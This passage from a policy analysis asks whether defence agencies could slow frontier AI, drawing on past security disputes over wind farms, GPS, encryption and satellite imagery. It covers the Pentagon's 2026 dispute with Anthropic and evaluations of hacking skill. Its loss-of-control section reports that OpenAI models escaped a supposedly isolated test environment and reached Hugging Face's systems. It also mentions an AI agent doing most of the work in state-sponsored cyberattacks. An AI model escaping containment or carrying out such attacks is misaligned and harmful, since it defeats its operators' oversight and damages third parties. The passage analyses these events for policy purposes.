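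American wind power comes close to an experiment on this point. In 2025 and 2026 the same administration cited national security against both offshore and onshore wind farms. The five offshore projects already had their permits, so the government had to order them to stop, and judges let them all resume within about six weeks. Onshore developers were still waiting for the Pentagon's opinion. Judge Immergut ruled for them too, but she could only tell the Pentagon to restart its reviews, and the first approvals came 11 weeks later. Offshore developers also had half-built wind farms, which gave judges a more urgent reason to act.

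Defence agencies did not always prevail, even when restrictions stayed in place by default. Software companies needed an export licence, satellite companies needed an operating licence, and only the Pentagon could switch off the GPS errors, yet the government eventually relaxed or ended all three restrictions. Defence agencies sometimes made smaller gains without any formal power. The NSA had no formal power over IBM when it bargained the company down to a 56-bit key, and the Pentagon bought up the Ikonos images of Afghanistan.

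The two attempts to build a mobile network beside the GPS band show how much it can matter whether a project needs its opponents' cooperation to go ahead. The company, Ligado, the frequencies and the main opponents were the same in 2012 and 2020. By 2020 Ligado was planning much weaker towers, further from the GPS band, and the reduced harm led the FCC, which had sided with the Pentagon in 2012, to overrule it. The network still never opened, because Ligado needed the cooperation of agencies that opposed it, and its likeliest customers did not want to lose Pentagon contracts. But Ligado still had debts from the first attempt, and a company without them might have got further.

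### Supply from elsewhere

Every long block concerned something that people could not get elsewhere. Wind sites and radio frequencies are tied to a place and cannot be imported, and in 1946 no foreign company sold reactors. Satellite images crossed borders easily, and the US government relaxed its limits as French, Russian and other sellers caught up.

The limit on American images of Israel only appears to be an exception. It stayed in force after sharper French images became available, but by then it protected very little.

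Restrictions can also create the foreign competition that undermines them. The United States stopped adding deliberate errors to civilian GPS signals before any rival system matched GPS, partly for fear that Europe would build one, but Europe built Galileo anyway. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, advises countries that produce a strategic technology to study why Europe went ahead with Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States.

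The histories of nuclear and cryptographic research suggest that the rival supplier can be domestic. American agencies wanted to control both kinds of research because publication could help an enemy. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission sweeping powers over nuclear research, but Admiral Inman could not get a much milder law for codes. Nuclear secrecy also worked best when the government controlled uranium and plants as well as ideas. Codes needed no such materials, so an American professor could undo the NSA's secrecy as easily as a foreign company could. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) uses cryptography as a warning to regulators, because cryptographic algorithms are immaterial, run on general-purpose hardware and have a very wide range of legitimate uses.

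The two fields also differed in other ways. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before the government did because they feared that Nazi Germany would use it. Few academic cryptographers saw a comparable danger in 1977. Congress also passed the Atomic Energy Act within a year of Hiroshima, before a civilian industry existed to oppose it. According to Hatz, historians of that period often conclude that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious controls politically possible. The ease of doing research on codes is probably the main reason the outcomes differed, but comparing only these two fields cannot isolate its effect.

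### Showing the harm

Officials without formal power did better when they could demonstrate a specific harm. American opposition to Galileo as a whole delayed it by a few months at most, whereas the narrower complaint about jamming the M-code led European engineers to change their signals. Inman, by contrast, could not show the harm without revealing secrets.

Where the law already favours the armed forces, their objections can be much vaguer. *HFD 2023 Not 45*, a ruling by Sweden's highest administrative court, concerned four wind turbines near the Såtenäs air base. The municipality had approved them in 2009. The armed forces appealed in 2012, the year the turbines began operating, and the government cancelled the building permits. The owner then applied for an environmental permit, arguing that nearly 1,000 turbines and masts already stood around the base, some closer and taller, and that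 the armed forces had not explained how these four would hamper flying.

The government refused again in April 2023. It said the turbines limited the armed forces' freedom of action in tactical flying, and gave little further detail. The court found this explanation sufficient. It said the rules leave very little room for anything else where a national defence interest is at stake.

### Mitigation in Sweden and Finland

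Sweden rejected the wind farms partly because it saw no technical fix, and the federal GPS committee gave a similar reason for opposing LightSquared in 2012. But whether anyone finds a fix depends partly on who has to look for one. The best evidence comes from comparing Sweden and Finland, NATO members on the same sea that both worry about Russia.

Finland's armed forces have at least as much power over wind farms as Sweden's. They give an opinion on every project taller than 50 metres, and a project they reject cannot go ahead, according to the Finnish Wind Power Association's *Radars and Finnish Defence Forces*. When they are unsure, they can ask the developer to pay VTT, a state research centre, to simulate how turbines of different heights and positions would affect military sensors. In one area on the Bay of Bothnia, the northern end of the Baltic, developers pay 50,000 euros per turbine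 towards radar, and the armed forces accept the turbines.

Sweden and Finland recently made opposite decisions about the Bothnian Bay. In July 2026 Sweden refused 11 more offshore wind farms, including Polargrund, off the town of Kalix at the head of the bay. In November Finland designated four areas in its economic zone for offshore wind (Mishra, *Finland designates four EEZ areas for wind power tenders*, 2026). The draft plan had put two of the four in the Bothnian Bay (BalticWind.EU, *Consultation launched on offshore wind power areas in the EEZ*, 2025). Finnish officials had obtained the armed forces' permission in advance for an earlier group of sites closer to shore, Windtech International reported.

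Finland has also held back wind power, though. Its government previously turned down 16 offshore wind applications for its economic zone because it was still preparing a law on offshore wind, according to Windtech International. On land, only about 4 per cent of the country's wind power lies east of Highway 5, which runs north through eastern Finland. In *Kirjallinen kysymys tuulivoimanrakentamisen kompensaatiomallista*, a written parliamentary question, Eskelinen (2026) blames mainly the limits set by military surveillance, and complains that the government has not acted on a proposal to let developers pay for compatible surveillance there.

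The military problem may also be harder in Sweden. Pål Jonson, the defence minister, mentioned the effect on Patriot missile batteries as well as warning times, according to De Ruiter (2024). The armed forces' press secretary told S&P Global in January 2025 that the turbines would also interfere with signals intelligence, and that Sweden had no legal basis for putting military systems on civilian structures. Part of the obstacle is therefore legal, and parliament could remove it by changing the law. The government has lately sounded less final. When it refused the Eystrasalt wind farm, it said the project was impossible "under the conditions that prevail today" (Regeringen, *Ansökan om tillstånd enligt lagen (1992:1140) om Sveriges ekonomiska zon m.m*, 2026). It had used no such qualification when it refused Delta North in 2024.

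### Dependence and losses

The armed forces gave way more readily when a restriction hurt their own operations. The Pentagon switched off the GPS errors in 1990 because its soldiers were carrying civilian receivers, and by the late 1990s it wanted secure commercial software. But military dependence on a civilian product did not always weaken a restriction. American forces rely heavily on commercial satellite images, yet in 2026 their government asked companies to withhold the images from everyone else. This did not hurt the Pentagon's operations, because it kept its own access.

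The number of firms that stood to lose seems to have mattered less. Mobile operators are among the richest companies in the United States, but they failed to get the 3 GHz band. The freeze on onshore wind went on for over a year although it affected projects in 21 states. Whether people already used the technology probably mattered more. Encryption and GPS had millions of users by the time the government relented, while most of the blocked wind farms and Ligado's network had investors but no users. The four turbines at Såtenäs were already running when the government ruled against them, but they belonged to one small company.

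### Judges and a nearby threat

Swedish judges deferred to the government and the objections held. American judges often did not defer, but they seldom decided the outcome. The government dropped the *Progressive* case after the secret came out, and it rewrote the encryption rules before the Supreme Court could consider them. Ligado's claim for compensation is still undecided. Judges clearly reversed the outcome only in the offshore wind dispute.

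A nearby threat strengthened the Swedish armed forces' objections. Jonson said that with a war so close, defence interests "must weigh very heavily". But the government had cancelled the Såtenäs permits by 2014, eight years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The 2026 decisions also don't simply follow the distance from Russia. offshoreWIND.biz's *Sweden Greenlights Two, Rejects 11 Offshore Wind Farms Over Defence Concerns* (2026) reports that the government approved Fyrskeppet, on the Gulf of Bothnia side, and refused Mareld and Västvind, off the west coast. War can also loosen a restriction, as the Gulf War did with the GPS errors. A threat probably matters most when lawmakers are writing the rules. Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act during the Korean War, and officials still impose secrecy orders under it.

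### Necessary and helpful conditions

Keeping a civilian technology out for years seems to require that the project needs someone's permission and that people have no other way to get the same thing. All five long blocks met both conditions. The objector must also continue to want the restriction. GPS met both conditions in 2000, but the Pentagon itself recommended ending the deliberate errors in the civilian signal after finding a substitute for them.

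The other conditions seem helpful but not necessary. The clearest evidence is the freeze on American onshore wind, which lasted 14 months even though nearly all of them were absent. The Pentagon did not specify the harm at individual sites, and its own staff had already agreed on mitigations. The freeze hurt hundreds of projects, a judge ruled against it, and the nearest war was thousands of kilometres away.

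*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that every dual-use technology with a material effect on state power has come under government authority "in national security applications". That qualifier makes the claim hard to refute, since governments control how their own armed forces use encryption or satellite images. But this control did not keep strong encryption or sharp satellite images from reaching the public.

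### A check from the Soviet Union

Nearly all of this evidence comes from countries with independent courts and private companies. The Soviet Union had neither, and its officials twice refused to build a national computer network.

In autumn 1959 Colonel Anatoly Kitov, deputy scientific head of a Defence Ministry computer centre, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing to connect all the country's computers. The network would help manage the economy in peacetime and switch to military work in a war. Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky led the commission that considered the plan. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *The Unified State Network of Computing Centers*, a tribute to Kitov, quotes his recollection that some two dozen people, mostly generals, heard the report and rejected it because military and civilian tasks should not mix. Gerovitch's short history, *Computer Networks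 in the Soviet Union*, gives the same reason. Kitov lost his post and his Communist Party membership.

The refusal fits the pattern, because the network needed the military's computers and civilian planners had no other supplier. But Kitov doubted the official reason, and later thought that officials were afraid of losing their jobs. He had also begun his letter by criticising the Defence Ministry's leaders for being slow to use computers, which probably hurt his case.

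Viktor Glushkov, a leading Soviet computer scientist, then designed a much larger civilian network, OGAS. It would have connected about 20,000 computers at factories and other workplaces to regional centres and a hub in Moscow. Reynolds (2017) reports in *The Soviet web* that Glushkov expected it to take 30 years and about 300,000 operators. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, considered the plan in 1970. Its two most powerful supporters were absent, and Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, pushed through a version that provided the computers without the links between them. Reynolds thinks the ministries feared for their power, and doubts that computers of the time could have handled the amount of data involved.

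The armed forces stopped the first plan, but a finance minister stopped the second without their help. Anyone who controls a decision point can use it to block a project, but can also choose to work with others. The Pentagon's research agency paid for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which connected its first computers in 1969. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters credits ARPANET's success to well-managed state subsidies and collaboration.

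### Pretexts and projects that would have failed anyway

Security may have been a pretext in some of these disputes. The freeze on American wind farms suited a President who already disliked them, and South Korea's refusals also protected Naver and Kakao from a stronger competitor. The conditions apply even if the objection is insincere, because an insincere objector also needs a decision point. But a pretext makes it harder to judge the defence establishment's own power. The Pentagon won its longest delays over wind power when the White House wanted the same result. It lost the vote on Ligado in 2020, when the administration was divided, and none of the American disputes clearly shows it holding out for long against a determined President.

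Sweden's security objections look less like a pretext, because a government that only wanted an excuse to stop offshore wind would have had little reason to approve two farms in July 2026. But the approvals may have been a small concession. Shortly after state-owned Vattenfall received its permit for one of the farms, Vidar, its chief executive said the company would not build it for now because it was not commercially viable.

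That is also the best evidence that many of the refused farms would not have gone ahead anyway. Vattenfall had already shelved Kriegers Flak, and the Danish Energy Agency received no bids for the first three areas it offered in its 2024 tenders. Sweden's 13 refusals in 2024 therefore probably prevented much less than the 30 gigawatts planned. They may matter more later, because developers have until 2036 to finish the two approved farms and can wait for the market to improve. The government says it could reconsider the refused areas once it has introduced auctions for offshore sites.

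Security objections probably explain only part of the delay to Ligado and to laser uranium enrichment. Ligado might have failed even without the Pentagon's objection, and the company licensed to enrich uranium with lasers had still not built an established business on the process years later. Objections can also deter projects that never appear in a list of refusals, because developers avoid places where they expect to lose. This is partly why eastern Finland has few wind turbines, although terrain, nature protection and reindeer herding also limit building there.

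The missing secret cases probably bias the results. A successful objection is most likely to stay secret when few people lose by it and the company or inventor obeys a request without complaint. If historians could see those cases, having few losers would probably look more important than it does here, and a default of "stop" less important.

### What 11 disputes can prove

The 11 disputes are too few to separate the eight conditions statistically, because each condition can be present or absent, which gives 256 possible combinations. The disputes are also not independent, since nine are American and the NSA was involved in both disputes over codes. The AI cases of 2026 and the two Soviet networks add a few more examples, but nobody yet knows how the AI cases will end.

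The two conditions look necessary because all five long blocks met both. But even if 45 per cent of all long blocks happened without one of the conditions, a random sample of five would all meet it about one time in 20, and these five are not a random sample. The count also depends on judgement. Someone who regarded Ligado as a business failure would have only four long blocks, and the 45 per cent would rise to 53.

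## Whether defence agencies could slow frontier AI

All five long blocks in the comparison stopped projects that needed permission and had no substitute from elsewhere. Frontier AI barely meets either condition in December 2026. Nobody in the United States needs a licence to train a model or sell it domestically, and models that anyone can download are only a few months behind the best. Defence agencies could therefore probably delay a release for weeks or a few months, or get developers to sell the public a weaker version than the government gets. Slowing the technology for years would take a new law and probably an agreement with China.

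| Condition that helps the objector | Frontier AI in December 2026 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The project needs permission | Not for training or domestic sale, but Commerce can demand an export licence overnight | Short delay |
| Nobody else supplies it | Open-weight models are three to seven months behind, depending on the ability | Short delay |
| The harm is specific | Officials can test how well a model hacks | Change of form |
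| No mitigation exists | Developers can filter requests or limit who gets the full model | Change of form |
| The armed forces can do without it | They want the best models themselves | Change of form |
| It has few users | It has a very large number, many of them paying | Short delay |
| Judges defer to the government | Two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic | Unclear |
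| A threat is near | Officials cite China as a reason to restrict models and also to build them faster | Unclear |

### Few developers and a measurable harm

The best argument for expecting more than this is that few companies build the leading models. An official who wants them to wait need persuade only a handful of chief executives, and the companies complied quickly with the requests of 2026. Training also takes vast data centres, which are as hard to hide as the uranium plants that made nuclear secrecy workable. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, and the cost of staying at the frontier at least doubles every year.

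The US government restricts exports of advanced chips but does not license data centres, and an American company that already owns chips can train whatever it likes. Even its export policy has wavered. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how the administration stopped sales of an Nvidia chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that July in return for a share of the revenue.

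The harm from frontier AI is easier to demonstrate than the harm Admiral Inman warned of, because his evidence was secret. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, and the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that in 18 months the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. Officials can run such tests on a new model and show its developer the results. Because the results identify specific problems to fix, developers mostly respond with filters and restricted versions.

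### How far behind open-weight models are

The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the ability being tested. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of the year.

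Open-weight models are further behind at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a gap of six to seven months.

A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an earlier version of K3.1 Pro, illustrates such a lag. The testers gave the model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, whereas the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The testers also simulated an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did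 so six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them.

Restricting American models therefore keeps their capabilities from attackers for only about half a year. That gives defenders time to repair many of the flaws a new model finds, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners first, but the delay is much too short to justify a permanent restriction.

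### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's biggest dispute with an AI company in 2026 began because Anthropic wanted to limit how the military used its model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and it was the first model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

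Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use of Claude but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI would make possible in surveillance. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used Claude. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports that a senior official called it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a supplier, but admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because the other companies were "just behind".

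On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's managers that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave them three days to accept his terms. If they refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats contradicted each other, since Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as a security risk in one case and as essential to national defence in the other.

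Anthropic refused. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal notices followed in early March under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on the first law. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The court also noted that officials kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic immediately after labelling it a sabotage risk.

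The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the label under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former US officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, DefenseScoop). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in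 three major cases since 2018.

Meanwhile the armed forces replaced Claude with other frontier models. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael now wants several suppliers, because the leading model changes from month to month. Another Pentagon official told the New York Times that the department had recently put a Google model into use within four days of its commercial release.

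The NSA wanted to keep using Anthropic's models. Mythos appeared less than two months after the break with the Pentagon, and the government let the NSA use versions of it on an "experimental" basis. The agency used it to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A senior official who had recently left said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". But DiMolfetta (2026) reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits. In July the Air Force told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, but within a month it told them to ignore the instruction for the time being.

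The Pentagon can keep using a model while the public waits for it, as it did with satellite images in 2026, so it has less reason to lift restrictions than it had with GPS in the Gulf War. Because the military wants to use frontier models, it is unlikely to oppose their development, but its demand does little to protect their release to everyone else.

The dispute also shows that the Pentagon could do little to slow a developer by ceasing to buy from it. Anthropic said the label had cost it billions of dollars in business, but it still announced Mythos in April and released Fable in June.

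### What a delay is worth

METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the length of tasks the best models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time a skilled person would need to do them. If that pace continues, the length will grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) during a delay of *t* months.

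| Delay | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days, the suspension of Fable 5 | 0.16 | 12 per cent |
| 30 days, the access period in the June order | 0.27 | 21 per cent |
| 3 months, the lag of the best open-weight model | 0.83 | 78 per cent |
| 14 months, as long as the freeze on onshore wind | 3.9 | About 15-fold |

The delays from repeated reviews would not accumulate. Suppose a developer finishes a model every two months and gives the government 30 days to review each one. The public would get every model a month late and stay 0.27 of a doubling behind, whether the practice lasted one year or ten. The lag would grow only if the developer had to wait for approval before starting its next model, or if lost sales left it with less money for training.

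The three-month lead over free models also limits how long a restriction is useful. If an agency held back an American model for 30 days, nobody could download an equivalent in that time. If it held the model back for 14 months, people could use a free equivalent for about 11 of them, and by the end free models would be far better than the one held back. The lead is longer in hacking, so a restriction aimed at hacking could be useful for up to seven months.

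These figures are rough. The doubling time could change, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

### Models that only their developers use

A developer that cannot release a model can still use it to build the next one, and can shift the computing power that would have served customers to research. A ban on release might speed up development slightly at first, but over a longer period the lost revenue would outweigh that gain. The June letter to Anthropic also shut out the company's foreign staff, but only for two weeks.

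If developers kept their best models to themselves, outsiders would find it harder to judge how fast AI was advancing. Raschka compared open-weight models with publicly available closed models. If companies stopped releasing new closed models, the measured gap would close within months, while the real gap might be growing. Foreign companies would slow down, because they could no longer train their models on the answers of the best American ones. But hospitals, banks and small software companies would have to defend themselves with older tools than the developers and the NSA had. The government might also know less, because the review in the June order leads up to a release, and a model its developer never meant to release might not go through it.

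### What would make a restriction last

A lasting restriction would have to require developers to get approval before going ahead. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) considered whether American courts would accept this. Both work for organisations concerned about catastrophic risks from AI and favour such controls. They think a licensing system for releases would probably survive, because the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms that researchers write but not the weights that training produces. Even if a court disagreed about the weights, a system with clear procedures for applicants could pass as an administrative restraint, which courts treat more leniently than a ban on publication.

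They consider administrative law the larger obstacle. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance, so it is doubtful that the Commerce Department could build a general licensing system out of its export powers. Even with a new law, rules written at the usual pace might be out of date by the time they took effect.

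Licensing would slow AI development if developers needed approval before training, but approval required only before release would just delay public access. Nuclear regulators require one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. Mark and Scher discuss a comparable arrangement for AI, with approval required before both training and release.

Congress has passed neither kind of law. The Remote Access Security Act would not require a licence to sell a model in the United States, but controls aimed at foreigners could still cut off Americans' access, as they did in June.

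Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which leaked in October. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws. Anthropic's draft would let models go ahead by default and put the burden of proof on officials, who had little success under that arrangement when they tried to block offshore wind farms. It would probably stop exceptionally dangerous models but no others.

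Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A bill also needs either a two-thirds majority in both houses or the signature of President Trump, who in May rejected even a voluntary 90-day review.

Classifying AI research would be harder to defend in court than licensing releases. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat classification as a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The trial judge in the *Progressive* case accepted the government's claim of such a threat, but no appeals court ruled on the question. A method for breaking a widely used encryption system would probably come closer to meeting this test than a better way of training models.

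The two rulings on the supply chain label suggest that judges would also disagree about emergency measures. The California court saw no urgency that excused the government from hearing Anthropic first. That reasoning could count against another export letter that gave a company 90 minutes to comply. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the label during a war, because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology".

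An American law would not bind Chinese developers, who publish the strongest open-weight models. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could cover nearly all the computing power that frontier AI needs, and the New York Times reports that some Chinese officials have privately discussed a form of arms control for AI. Nobody yet knows how such an agreement would work, and it could not recall the weights that people have already downloaded.

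### Misuse and loss of control

AI safety researchers worry about *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Defence agencies have so far focused on what enemies might do with a model. In August the administration told developers that its reviews would check whether models could help with biological weapons or with breaking into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The pause in research on codes was partly meant to keep discoveries from China. More than 1,300 AI workers have called for slower development, and some officials have responded, "What about China?"

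The reviews would have missed the best-known containment failure of the year, because they covered public releases and the failure happened during OpenAI's own tests. In July the company disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, had got out of a test environment it believed was isolated. They found a previously unknown flaw and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* objects to calling the models rogue, because they were doing what OpenAI had told them to do and nobody had reliably enforced any limits. The New York Times reported in August that Trump had recently shown no concern about such incidents.

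The older disputes suggest that defence agencies would act on loss of control of an AI if it affected their own systems. The armed forces objected to wind turbines and Ligado's towers because the structures or signals might accidentally disturb military equipment, even though no enemy was using them. An AI system that escaped control in a military network would do the same kind of harm, and it would look to the NSA much like an ordinary intrusion. If a system misbehaved only on its developer's computers, defence agencies would have less reason to intervene and no formal decision point at which to do so.

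Tests for misuse might still catch some of these models by accident, since a model that is good at breaking into guarded networks is probably also good at escaping from one. But these tests measure ability, not whether a model tends to ignore its instructions. The appeals court's majority worried about the opposite failure, a model with so many limits that it stops working when soldiers need it. A customer with that worry is likely to press developers for fewer restrictions.

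### If the estimate is wrong

The agencies could slow frontier AI by much more than a few months. Chinese companies distil American models, so part of the foreign competition depends on American releases. Officials may also be stopping releases in secret, as Axios reported in December. A lasting restriction would most likely follow a disaster. Mark and Scher point out that governments usually regulate after one, as the United States did when it created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has already compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons". After a serious attack that used AI, Congress might impose a licensing system as quickly as it passed the Atomic Energy Act, though it would now face an established industry.

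The agencies could also have almost no influence. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that restricting Mythos made little sense when freely available models had come so close to matching it. The same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren took this to mean that these agencies no longer believed they could keep such abilities from criminals and hostile states.

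The July test of Kimi K3 suggests that Uren was too early, since the model failed the hardest hacking tasks that the best closed models often completed. But Epoch AI reported in late October that another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, any hacking capability that a restriction keeps from attackers today will be free to download by about July 2027.
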